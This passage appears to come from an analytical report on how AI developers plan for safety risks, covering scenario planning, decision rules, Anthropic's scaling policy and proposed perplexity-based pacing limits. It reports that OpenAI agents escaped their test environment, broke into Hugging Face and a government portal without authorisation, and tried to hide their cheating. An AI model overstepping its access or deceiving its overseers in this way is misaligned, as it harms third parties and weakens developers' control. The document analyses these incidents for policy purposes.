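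These rules may not cover an incident like July's. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in July. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to hide their cheating, but it's debatable whether that was enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's rules may not cover the internal research model that did most of the work in the incident. A developer's plan should therefore set its own, lower threshold for notifying people affected by its models.

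OpenAI's handling of an Australian case shows why. On 18 June, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a government health services portal and opened public and private files. The authorities said the files contained no personal data. Mediafax reports that OpenAI discovered the access 54 days later, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the timing and manner of the notification unacceptable, according to 新京报. ITPro reports that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

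A 15-day deadline would have halved the second of Australia's delays but wouldn't have shortened the first. These deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, and for 54 days OpenAI didn't know there was anything to report.

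## Planning strategy for several possible futures

Besides planning its response to emergencies, a developer has to decide where to put its people and money over the next three years. That decision has to work whether AI progress speeds up, continues as before or stalls. Planners therefore describe several futures, test each plan in all of them, and look for a plan that does tolerably well whichever one occurs.

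### How to build the set

Planners start by listing what they don't know, then keep only the uncertainties that could change the decision. For an AI developer, these probably include how fast AI will progress, how hard it is to make capable models safe, and how careful rivals will be. Planners can leave out an uncertainty such as the price of electricity if the company would fund the same safety research whatever the price.

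Three uncertainties with two possible outcomes each give eight possible futures, more than most executives will think through properly. Planners usually pick three or four that are plausible and in which different plans would work best. They then work out how each plan would do in each future, including those its supporters would rather not discuss. They also write down the early signs of each future, who will watch for them, and what the company will do if they appear.

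People who plan for a handful of futures can only choose from those they imagine. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed a way to address this limitation in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), an early account of robust decision making. Their method is for "deep uncertainty", where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. Analysts use a computer model to test a plan against hundreds or even millions of combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to address it, and run the tests again. A plan is robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

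Lempert and David Groves tried this on a Southern California water agency's long-term plan in a 2010 study. The plan tended to become very expensive if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. The plan performed better across the range of futures when the agency could add measures as it saw shortages coming, and better still when it also started some of them early. These comparisons did not require agreement on a climate forecast.

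An AI developer can copy the reasoning more easily than the computation. Water engineers can check their models against decades of records, but nobody has a comparable model of how a safety budget affects the chance of a disaster. A developer can still ask what would have to be true for its current plan to fail badly. This exercise takes little effort, though it is often uncomfortable.

### One table, three answers

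Suppose a developer has a fixed safety budget. Plan 1 spends it all on preparing for a sudden jump in capability, for example through containment and security. Plan 2 spends it all on stopping present-day misuse, and plan 3 splits it between the two. The losses in the table are invented and in arbitrary units. A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best plan for that future.

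| | Gradual progress | Sudden jump | Slow progress | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1: all on the jump | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Plan 2: all on present misuse | 20 | 100 | 15 | 100 | 50 |
| Plan 3: split | 30 | 65 | 20 | 65 | 15 |

A planner who wants to minimize the worst loss picks plan 1, which loses at most 60. It loses that much in the gradual future, where the company has neglected misuse to prepare for a jump that didn't happen.

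A planner who is willing to use probabilities might give gradual progress 55%, a sudden jump 10% and slow progress 35%. The expected loss from plan 2 is then

0.55 × 20 + 0.10 × 100 + 0.35 × 15 = 26.25,

compared with 30 for plan 3 and 52 for plan 1, so plan 2 wins.

Plan 3 has the smallest maximum regret, where regret is a plan's loss minus the best plan's loss in the same future. In the gradual future, for example, plan 1 loses 60 and the best plan loses 20, so plan 1's regret is 40. Plan 3 is not the best plan in any future, but it is never more than 15 units behind the best.

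Minimising expected loss makes sense when a developer has decent probabilities, but a developer planning for a jump doesn't have them. Minimising the worst loss needs no probabilities, but it uses only each plan's largest loss and ignores the rest of the table. A developer following this rule would still choose plan 1 if that plan lost 59 in every future.

Minimising regret uses more of the table, but the answer can change when someone adds a plan that nobody wants. Suppose plan 4 is to halt development altogether, with losses of 90, 10 and 80. None of the rules selects it, but its low loss in a jump raises plan 3's regret in that column from 15 to 55 and plan 1's from 0 to 40. Plan 1's largest regret is then 40, and the rule now picks plan 1. Anyone using regret should check whether the answer depends on an option that nobody would choose.

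It is often more useful to ask how far the probabilities would have to move before the answer changed. Let *p* be the chance of a jump, and keep the other two futures in the ratio 55 to 35. The expected losses are then

- plan 1: 52.2(1 − *p*) + 50*p*
- plan 2: 18.1(1 − *p*) + 100*p*
- plan 3: 26.1(1 − *p*) + 65*p*

Plan 2 is best until *p* reaches about 19%, plan 3 from there to about 64%, and plan 1 above that. Two executives who put the chance of a jump at 25% and 60% can therefore both support plan 3 without resolving their disagreement. The range also depends on the losses. If the losses in a jump were in the thousands, they could determine the choice of plan under every rule.

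The same thresholds determine how strong an early sign has to be. If the initial chance of a jump is 10%, a sign slightly more than twice as likely before a jump as otherwise would raise the chance past 19%. Reaching 64% would take a sign about 16 times as likely. A new model that beats the company's written forecasts by a wide margin might justify moving from plan 2 to a split budget, but it probably wouldn't justify putting everything on the jump. The sign also has to come early enough. If building a containment team takes a year, three months' warning is too short, and the company has to split the budget before it sees any sign.

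### Futures other people have written

Planners don't have to invent every future themselves, though the published ones differ a lot in what they assume.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, is a detailed story in which AI automates coding and then AI research, producing superintelligence within about a year. China steals an American company's model weights. The story has two endings. In one, the company races on with a model that is hiding its true goals, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company goes back to a model whose reasoning people can read, and brings in outside experts. The story compares two responses to the same explosive progress, so it can't show how either would work without that progress. Its events support tight security, readable AI reasoning and giving someone the power to stop development.

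Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue for nearly the opposite in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's effects to take decades because businesses and public bodies adopt new methods slowly, even when the methods improve quickly. They favour resilience, meaning better defences and faster recovery throughout society, and ordinary controls such as audits and monitoring. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, partly because this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies' safeguards. A measure that makes sense in the *AI 2027* scenario could therefore do harm if AI develops as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

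Someone who had read only *AI 2027* would choose plan 1 from the invented table, and someone who had read only Narayanan and Kapoor would probably choose plan 2. The events of 2026 haven't settled which view is right. Capabilities have risen very fast, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about adoption. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, which counts against relying on ordinary controls, but OpenAI responded by improving two such controls, its monitoring and its off switch.

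Around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the UK's Government Office for Science combined five uncertainties (capability, ownership and access, safety, how widely people use AI, and geopolitics) into five futures for 2030, without giving any of them a probability. It wrote them for policymakers, but each one also suggests different work for a developer.

| Future | What happens by 2030 | Work that would help most |
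|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Capable but erratic open models cause harm through misuse and accidents | Defensive tools that work against other people's models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Companies automate many jobs and the public turns against AI | Help for workers, and advice to governments |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems, with a busy trade in malicious tools | Fraud and cyber defence, and shared threat intelligence |
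| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | People depend on a system too general for anyone to test fully | Containment, monitoring and security |
| AI Disappoints | Progress and adoption both fall short of what investors hoped | Cheap safeguards against present misuse |

In the last future, AI can only just manage simple multi-step tasks in 2030, a level that real systems have already passed. A slow future written today would have to describe progress stalling at a much higher level, or businesses taking years to use what already exists. Planners who borrow a published set of futures should check whether any are out of date in this way before they put numbers in the columns.

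### Anthropic's three cases

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains an early example of a developer's plan for several possible futures. The company was fairly confident that progress would be fast, though it acknowledged that its own work might have biased this view. The futures it planned for differed in how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe.

In the optimistic case, existing training methods are largely sufficient. The main remaining dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power, so Anthropic might focus on helping policymakers with those. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility but enough scientific work can prevent it, and Anthropic's job is to find safe ways to train powerful models and spread those methods. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people. Anthropic would try to prove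 this and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building one.

The company called its strategy a "portfolio approach". It would develop techniques for making models safer, which matter most if the problem turns out to be manageable. It would also develop ways of measuring how safe models are, which would help to show which case is true. If the safety techniques kept failing, that failure would be evidence for the pessimistic case.

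Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic case might look just like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot. It proposed to act as though the pessimistic case might be true until it had enough evidence against it. That is a sensible default, but the company didn't say how much evidence would be enough. It also believed that it had to work with the most capable models to do useful safety research, and admitted that this could speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. The portfolio therefore does the most harm in the pessimistic case, where the research doesn't solve the problem and the company has helped dangerous models arrive sooner.

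The optimistic case also needs a plan. In *AI #197*, thezvi argues that people have no good plan even for a superintelligence that does what they want, because strong forces would push them to hand it control anyway. Planners whose scenarios are all disasters can easily miss this problem.

### Promises that depend on competitors

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its competitors as a major uncertainty. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3 of the policy, released in February, separated what Anthropic expects to achieve alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of its own plans are now public goals on which it will grade itself, and it says these are not hard commitments.

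In an appendix, the company sets out what it will do in three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models (those that cross its threshold for automating AI research), while the third applies regardless of what the models can do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
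| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic said it made the change because a careful developer that stopped alone could leave the least careful ones to set the pace. The table contains no promise to delay in that situation, a close race with at least one careless rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. If it went ahead mainly because its models added little to risks that others were creating anyway, it would have to publish a comparison with its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing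 and describe its efforts to get governments to act. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, would have to approve. These procedural requirements are substantial, but they don't rule out any decision.

Critics said that Anthropic had dropped a promise. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, urged the company to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause even if competitors did not. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

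Anthropic replies with the same argument about stopping alone. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In April 2026, it added that it might pause even where the appendix doesn't require it to. The old promise also had an escape clause in version 2.2, which allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

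The critics are right that the promise is weaker, especially in the future where outsiders would most want it to hold. Anthropic may still be right that keeping it in that future would do little good. A more practical problem is that the new promises take effect only when there is "clear" or "strong" evidence about models that competitors have mostly not released. The appendix doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait when it can't tell how careful its rivals are. Independent inspection of every leading developer would make the promises much stronger, even if their wording stayed the same.

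The Future of Life Institute also graded nine companies on existential safety, which includes their strategy for avoiding extinction-level risks, their internal monitoring and their safety research. A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Existential safety was the weakest of the six areas graded. The panel credited the companies with constructive attempts, such as Anthropic's classifiers, but judged these attempts "entirely inadequate" and said that detecting a problem is not the same as preventing it.

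These grades are averages of expert opinion, and the experts chose their own weights. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and nearly everything OpenAI built in response. Grades covering the second half of the year might be higher for monitoring, and perhaps for strategy too, because both leading companies have since proposed ways of slowing down.

### Limits that developers would share

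Calls for a shared slowdown had been growing since the summer. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that staff at the leading companies had asked Washington to help draw up a slowdown plan. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that the companies' support for a pause depended on well-resourced rivals in several countries, including the US and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. Nobody had offered to go first, or said what would start a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

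A condition like that is hard to meet. If five developers each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because one company's decision affects the others, and this is the main argument for going first. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Sam Altman said in September that companies should start giving the public confidence in their safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that OpenAI would need governments mainly for international coordination.

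On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. The company had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

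Six weeks corresponds to an increase of about 29% in effective scale at the growth rate in Anthropic's own example of a normal year. That is a real but small disadvantage in a close race, so rivals have little reason to fear that doing the same would ruin them. Amodei doesn't expect voluntary steps to be enough. UA.News reports that he wants federal law to require risk assessments before each new training run and before internal use, and to let a regulator ban the release of a model that is too dangerous.

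A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* explains that developers could raise these limits as safety techniques improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, alongside other tests, as a common measure.

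Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *P*(*tᵢ*),

where *N* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the test and *P*(*tᵢ*) is the probability the model gave to the correct token at each point. A log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. At 0.70 the figure is about 50%.

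OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case a week earlier in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. A recent model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for reading models' written reasoning.

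Pachocki's proposal is a fairly pure example of this planning method. He doesn't claim to know which abilities are coming, so he proposes tying a commitment to a measurable sign. The sign also works whether people or AI systems do the research, which matters because he thinks AI could set off an avalanche of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. But he set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes, so there is not yet a commitment that anyone could keep or break.

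Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw serious drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models. The older GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902), but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

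Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from reasoning. Kaplan also worries that a limit meant to make development safer could lead developers to game the measure or put more effort into reinforcement learning. That method is riskier because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes a similar observation from OpenAI's graph. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart with little difference in pretraining, so nearly all of the progress between them came from later stages. thezvi also warns that scores depend on the test data and on how a developer splits text into tokens, which makes comparisons between companies difficult. Even so, thezvi thinks the measure is useful. A METR employee, speaking personally, judged it much better for pacing than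 computing power alone, because so much progress comes from using that power more efficiently. Kaplan's figures support this. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家, so a limit set at that level would have missed them.

Kaplan would combine several measures: tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also suggests that developers wait for a period before using a new model to build its successor. A combination is harder to game than any single number but also harder to agree on, and companies may disagree about which measure counts when the results conflict. One workable compromise would be to let any one measure trigger a review and require the auditors' agreement before work continues.

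A slowdown by American developers would not bind developers in China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that the size of the American lead over authoritarian states limits how far democracies can slow down, and that they should keep that lead as large as possible. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down, because American fears of losing have persisted even though evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind. A developer whose strategy depends on the size of the lead can guard against this by writing down now how many months ahead would be enough, how it will measure the lead, and what it will do when the lead reaches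 that size.

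## When one scenario dominates the plan

A developer can describe several scenarios and still spend nearly all its time and money preparing for one of them. That can be the right choice if the scenario is bad enough and the preparation would help. But it can also happen without anyone choosing it, and then the developer may not learn what it neglected until something goes wrong.

### How one scenario takes over

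One scenario can dominate a plan partly because of how expected losses add up. A 2% chance of losing 10,000 units adds 200 to the expected loss, while a 90% chance of losing 100 adds only 90. Planners who add up expected losses will often find that one extreme scenario they consider unlikely makes up most of the total.

Work on a scenario is also easier to fund when the scenario comes with tests. The team can show that a model's score rose from 40% to 60%, while a team worried about slow changes in public opinion may have only an argument. Once lawmakers write a scenario into a statute, or the company ties it to a capability threshold, work on it becomes compulsory. Staff have to finish those tests before a release, so they postpone optional work.

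Leaders may also share the same fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July 2026 that almost every AI leader its writers asked in private named the same greatest worry, a killer pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly for anyone to stop. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described two habits of mind that strengthen such fears. People pay more attention to risks that come easily to mind, so air travel worries them more than heat waves do. They also tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is, which Sunstein called probability neglect.

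The organisation then builds its teams around the dominant scenario. Twenty researchers will find more evidence about their subject than two will, so next year's planners will see one well-documented threat and one vague one, partly because of where the company put its researchers.

### What larger losses do to the choice

In the invented loss table for a safety budget, a developer could spend it all preparing for a sudden jump in capability, spend it all addressing present-day misuse, or split it between the two. Suppose the losses in a jump are ten or a hundred times larger and the losses in the other futures stay the same. The next table shows how likely a jump has to be for each plan to have the lowest expected loss.

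| Losses in a jump | Misuse-only plan is best | Split plan is best | Jump-only plan is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | Below 19% | 19% to 64% | Above 64% |
| 10 times larger | Below 2.2% | 2.2% to 15% | Above 15% |
| 100 times larger | Below 0.23% | 0.23% to 1.7% | Above 1.7% |

If there is no jump, the jump-only plan loses about 26.1 units more than the split plan on average. If there is a jump, it originally loses 15 units less. Making the jump's losses *k* times larger raises that saving to 15*k*, so the jump-only plan is better when

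15*k* × *p* > 26.1 × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance of a jump.

The decision rules that ignore probabilities are even more sensitive. With losses ten times larger, the jump-only plan has the smallest worst loss (500, compared with 650 for the split plan) and the smallest maximum regret (40, compared with 150). A planner using either rule would choose it even if the chance of a jump were one in a million.

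Letting one scenario dominate a plan isn't necessarily a mistake. If a jump would do a hundred times more damage, and preparation would prevent a good share of it, ignoring a 2% chance would be reckless. But the calculation assumes that preparation prevents the same share of a much larger disaster. Suppose instead that a jump does an extra 6,000 units of damage whatever the company has done. The three losses are then 6,050, 6,100 and 6,065, and the jump-only plan still saves only 15 units compared with the split plan. The chance of a jump would again have to be above 64% to justify the jump-only plan. Planners should therefore consider how much of the loss their spending would prevent, as well as how large the loss would be.

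The original figures also show diminishing returns. Spending the first half of the budget on the jump reduces its loss from 100 to 65, and spending the second half reduces it only to 50. The case for giving the jump a large share of the money is therefore stronger than the case for giving it everything.

A harder problem is that, with the largest losses, the choice depends on whether the chance of a jump is 1% or 3%, which nobody can measure. Anyone who loses the argument can also reopen it by assuming the damage would be ten times larger.

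### Britain's plan for influenza

The best-documented case of this problem comes from public health. *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), found that Britain had relied too heavily on one scenario, an influenza pandemic. The national risk assessments contained only two reasonable worst-case scenarios for infectious disease.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic | Other new infectious disease |
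|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population harmed | 200 deaths, 2,000 other casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, half the population harmed | 101 to 1,000 deaths, 2,000 to 10,000 other casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, half the population harmed | 200 deaths, 2,000 other casualties |

Officials modelled the smaller scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. In 2019 they assumed basic contact tracing would control such an outbreak. No scenario covered a disease other than influenza that spread through the whole population, as Covid-19 did.

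The planners focused on influenza because experts across the Western world advised that it was the greatest large-scale threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. But in 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed Britain's response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, worried that people would treat a reasonable worst case as a prediction. In 2013 an expert committee called a SARS-like outbreak likely but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact beyond that, yet the health department used SARS as its only model.

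The country had one national pandemic strategy, published in 2011. Planners meant it to be adaptable, on the thinking "ready for flu, ready for anything". They assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die, which meant up to 837,500 deaths based on the 2020 population. The stated aim was to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. The strategy contained little about stopping the virus, because planners thought it would almost certainly spread whatever the government did. Nobody updated the strategy before Covid-19 arrived, and the government then virtually abandoned it.

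Britain also had fewer backup plans than it seemed. From 2008 to 2019, official risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked to see the plan but did not receive one, and was not satisfied that one had ever existed.

It is less clear how much of the failure came from having a single scenario. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that preparing for the wrong virus was a smaller error than the "flawed doctrine" of managing a pandemic's effects instead of preventing them. Hancock had been responsible for the strategy since 2018, but his predecessor agreed with him, and England's chief medical officer partly agreed. John Edmunds, who models infectious diseases, traced the doctrine to the influenza scenario, which largely left out any effort to stop the disease. If he is right, a coronavirus scenario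 written the same way might only have given Britain a second plan for coping with deaths.

Katharine Hammond, who directed the government's emergency planning secretariat, said it was unreasonable to plan for everything and that her staff "did not realistically have the capacity" for multiple pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity is a fair reason not to write fifty detailed plans, but one more scenario, in which something like SARS spread as easily as influenza, would have raised the question of how to test and trace millions of people. Hallett also rejected the claim that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19, since SARS and the related disease MERS had both appeared in the previous two decades.

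Hallett recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios, along with ways to prevent each emergency. The UK Government (2025) agreed that planners should not use one scenario in isolation. It said its guidance already required departments to write several, and promised to show the variations more prominently. Officials were also preparing separate response plans for diseases that spread by different routes, starting with respiratory ones.

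However, the government kept a challenging reasonable worst case as its benchmark for building general emergency capabilities. This division seems sensible, because one severe scenario can help show how many laboratories or ambulances a country might need, but choosing between suppressing a disease and living with it requires several scenarios.

### How far the comparison holds

An AI developer can also miss a case that falls between two scenarios. Anthropic's risk reports cover people who use its models to make biological or chemical weapons, and models that deliberately tamper with an organisation's systems. An agent that hacks another company as a shortcut to finishing its task doesn't fit either description well. OpenAI's agents did roughly this to Hugging Face in July. In February, Anthropic's sabotage scenario still included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but later versions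 dropped them.

Like Britain with its missing SARS plan, Anthropic counted on a protection that nobody had checked. Its biology classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

The comparison fails in other ways. The British government couldn't stop new viruses from appearing, but a developer can delay or withhold a model that would create a danger. British planners neglected prevention, while AI safety frameworks mostly cover prevention and include less on what to do once it fails. Human attackers, and perhaps some AI systems, would also study the defences against them, which viruses don't do.

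Developers also revise their plans much more often. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. But revising a document doesn't necessarily widen its scope. The August risk report covered the same four broad areas as February's.

### Whether biological weapons get too much attention

One piece of evidence that biology dominates is a June letter asking Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI division were among the signatories. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes the letter as calling this "a rare moment of agreement" among groups that are often at odds.

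Anthropic's risk reports are the clearest example. Two of the four threats they cover involve biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by thezvi on the report's cybersecurity content, points out that hacking has no chapter, rating or threshold there but did more than anything else to change the document. thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but finds the omission odd and thinks the company has to deal with them in practice.

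The incidents of 2026 seem to support the critics, because the ones that forced developers to change their plans involved agents breaking into computer systems. OpenAI had also watched its hacking test less closely than the uses of its models it thought were riskier. A dominant scenario can create that kind of gap, although OpenAI didn't say that biology had drawn its attention away.

The evidence suggests that developers across the industry plan for more than one kind of disaster. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) found an emerging consensus on three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. Every member's framework covered at least two. Hacking was OpenAI's concern about the model it slowed down in August 2026, and the executives who were planning for public anger after a disaster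 thought a cyberattack was the most likely cause. Even Anthropic puts strong cybersecurity safeguards on its public models, so a company may be working on a risk even if its framework has no chapter on it.

Researchers don't single out weapons in their estimates either. According to Axios, 272 researchers ranked 24 risks from AI in a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. They estimated a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI's dangerous capabilities, even with efforts to reduce the risks, and the same chance from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A large cyberattack could cause that much financial damage without killing many people, so the estimates don't show that biological risks deserve most of the attention.

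Incident counts are a poor way to judge whether developers prepared too much for pathogens and too little for agents. If a serious biological attack had a 1% chance of happening in 2026, by far the most likely outcome was that none would happen. Break-ins by agents are more frequent, and those in 2026 did far less damage than a pandemic would. They are good evidence that developers had underprepared for agents, but they do little to show that developers had overprepared for pathogens.

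The charge therefore fits the list in Anthropic's risk reports better than it fits the industry. A breakdown of each company's spending by scenario would be a better test than the number of chapters. The shared fear of pathogens has also had at least one good effect, which is that rival companies are asking Congress to act on DNA screening. Congress is more likely to act when rivals ask for the same thing, and screening could stop an attacker whichever model they used, including an open-weight model that no company can monitor.

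### Reasons to concentrate

Anthropic justifies studying a few threats closely by arguing that the resulting safeguards often work against other threats. Some clearly do. For example, security that stops a thief from copying a model's weights works whether the thief wants a weapon or a competing product. In its February report, Anthropic also expected that its classifiers for known weapons might be useful against new ones.

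The same report shows the limits of this. Anthropic had automatic systems that looked for people developing biological weapons, but it had not aimed them at sabotage by its own models, and they didn't cover all internal use. Safeguards built for one threat seem to carry over best to similar threats. A developer can check this with little effort by asking which of its existing safeguards would have caught an incident it hadn't planned for.

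Researchers in AI safety give several other reasons for assuming the worst, and people often confuse them. One is that an attacker or a misaligned model may be searching for the weak point. If it can choose among a thousand actions, the fact that only one is dangerous does little to reduce the risk. This is a good reason to test safeguards severely but a poor reason to plan for a single scenario, because an attacker who finds one route well defended can try another.

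Cryptographers assume the worst for a different reason. They suppose that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a code that survives this will also work in easier conditions. That reasoning supports concentrating on the hardest case when the other cases are milder versions of the same problem. It doesn't apply when the cases are different problems, as with influenza and Covid-19, or a novice with a pathogen and an AI agent with a stolen password.

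Another reason is that effort should go where it changes the outcome most. Suppose the chance of avoiding a disaster follows an S-shaped logistic curve as safety work accumulates. If the chance is currently *s*, a small amount of extra work raises it in proportion to

*s* × (1 − *s*).

This is 0.25 when *s* is 50%, and about 0.01 when *s* is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good at 50% as at either extreme. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect. But the most extreme scenario may be nearly hopeless, in which case the money would do more good elsewhere.

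Worst-case thinking can even be a reason to plan for many scenarios. If a project could fail in 50 independent ways, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one failure is about 64%. Eliminating the most frightening one lowers that only to about 63%.

The strongest reason to concentrate on one scenario is that some harm is irreversible. A company can restore a hacked server and learn from the mistake, but nobody can recall a virus that is already spreading. In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) criticised precaution as a general principle but defended maximin, the rule of minimising the worst loss, for cases where that loss would be catastrophic and science can't supply probabilities. Hallett also wanted planners to give less weight to likelihood so that they would prepare for improbable events. Although she objected to Britain's narrow choice of disasters, she did not object to its willingness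 to imagine terrible ones.

### The risks of precaution

The precautionary principle, in its strong form, calls for action against a possible harm even when nobody can show that the harm is likely. Sunstein objected in 2003 that this "leads in no direction at all", because regulating, doing nothing and every step in between carry risks. People think the principle gives clear advice only because they see some of the risks and miss others. He called one form of this "system neglect", which means focusing on the immediate problem and overlooking a measure's wider effects.

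AI developers have already had this problem. In July, for example, Claude's safeguards hindered Hugging Face's defenders. Concentrating on one threat can also lead developers to neglect another.

Sunstein's objection changes the invented calculation considerably. The extreme scenario had looked decisive partly because the table contained no other extreme losses. With the jump's losses a hundred times larger, the jump-only plan was best once the chance of a jump passed 1.7%. Suppose that, if there is no jump, neglecting present-day misuse creates a 2% chance of a separate disaster costing 5,000 units, and that the split plan avoids it. This adds 100 units to the jump-only plan's expected loss if there is no jump. That plan would then be best only if the chance of a jump were above about 7.8%.

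A review essay, *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, found merit in Sunstein's criticism but argued that his own proposals failed to solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis. For AI, the main problem is that many of the numbers would be guesses. Still, a planner can list the harm a precaution might do without being able to put a number on it, and that is enough to stop people treating the precaution as harmless.

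### Remedies and what they cost

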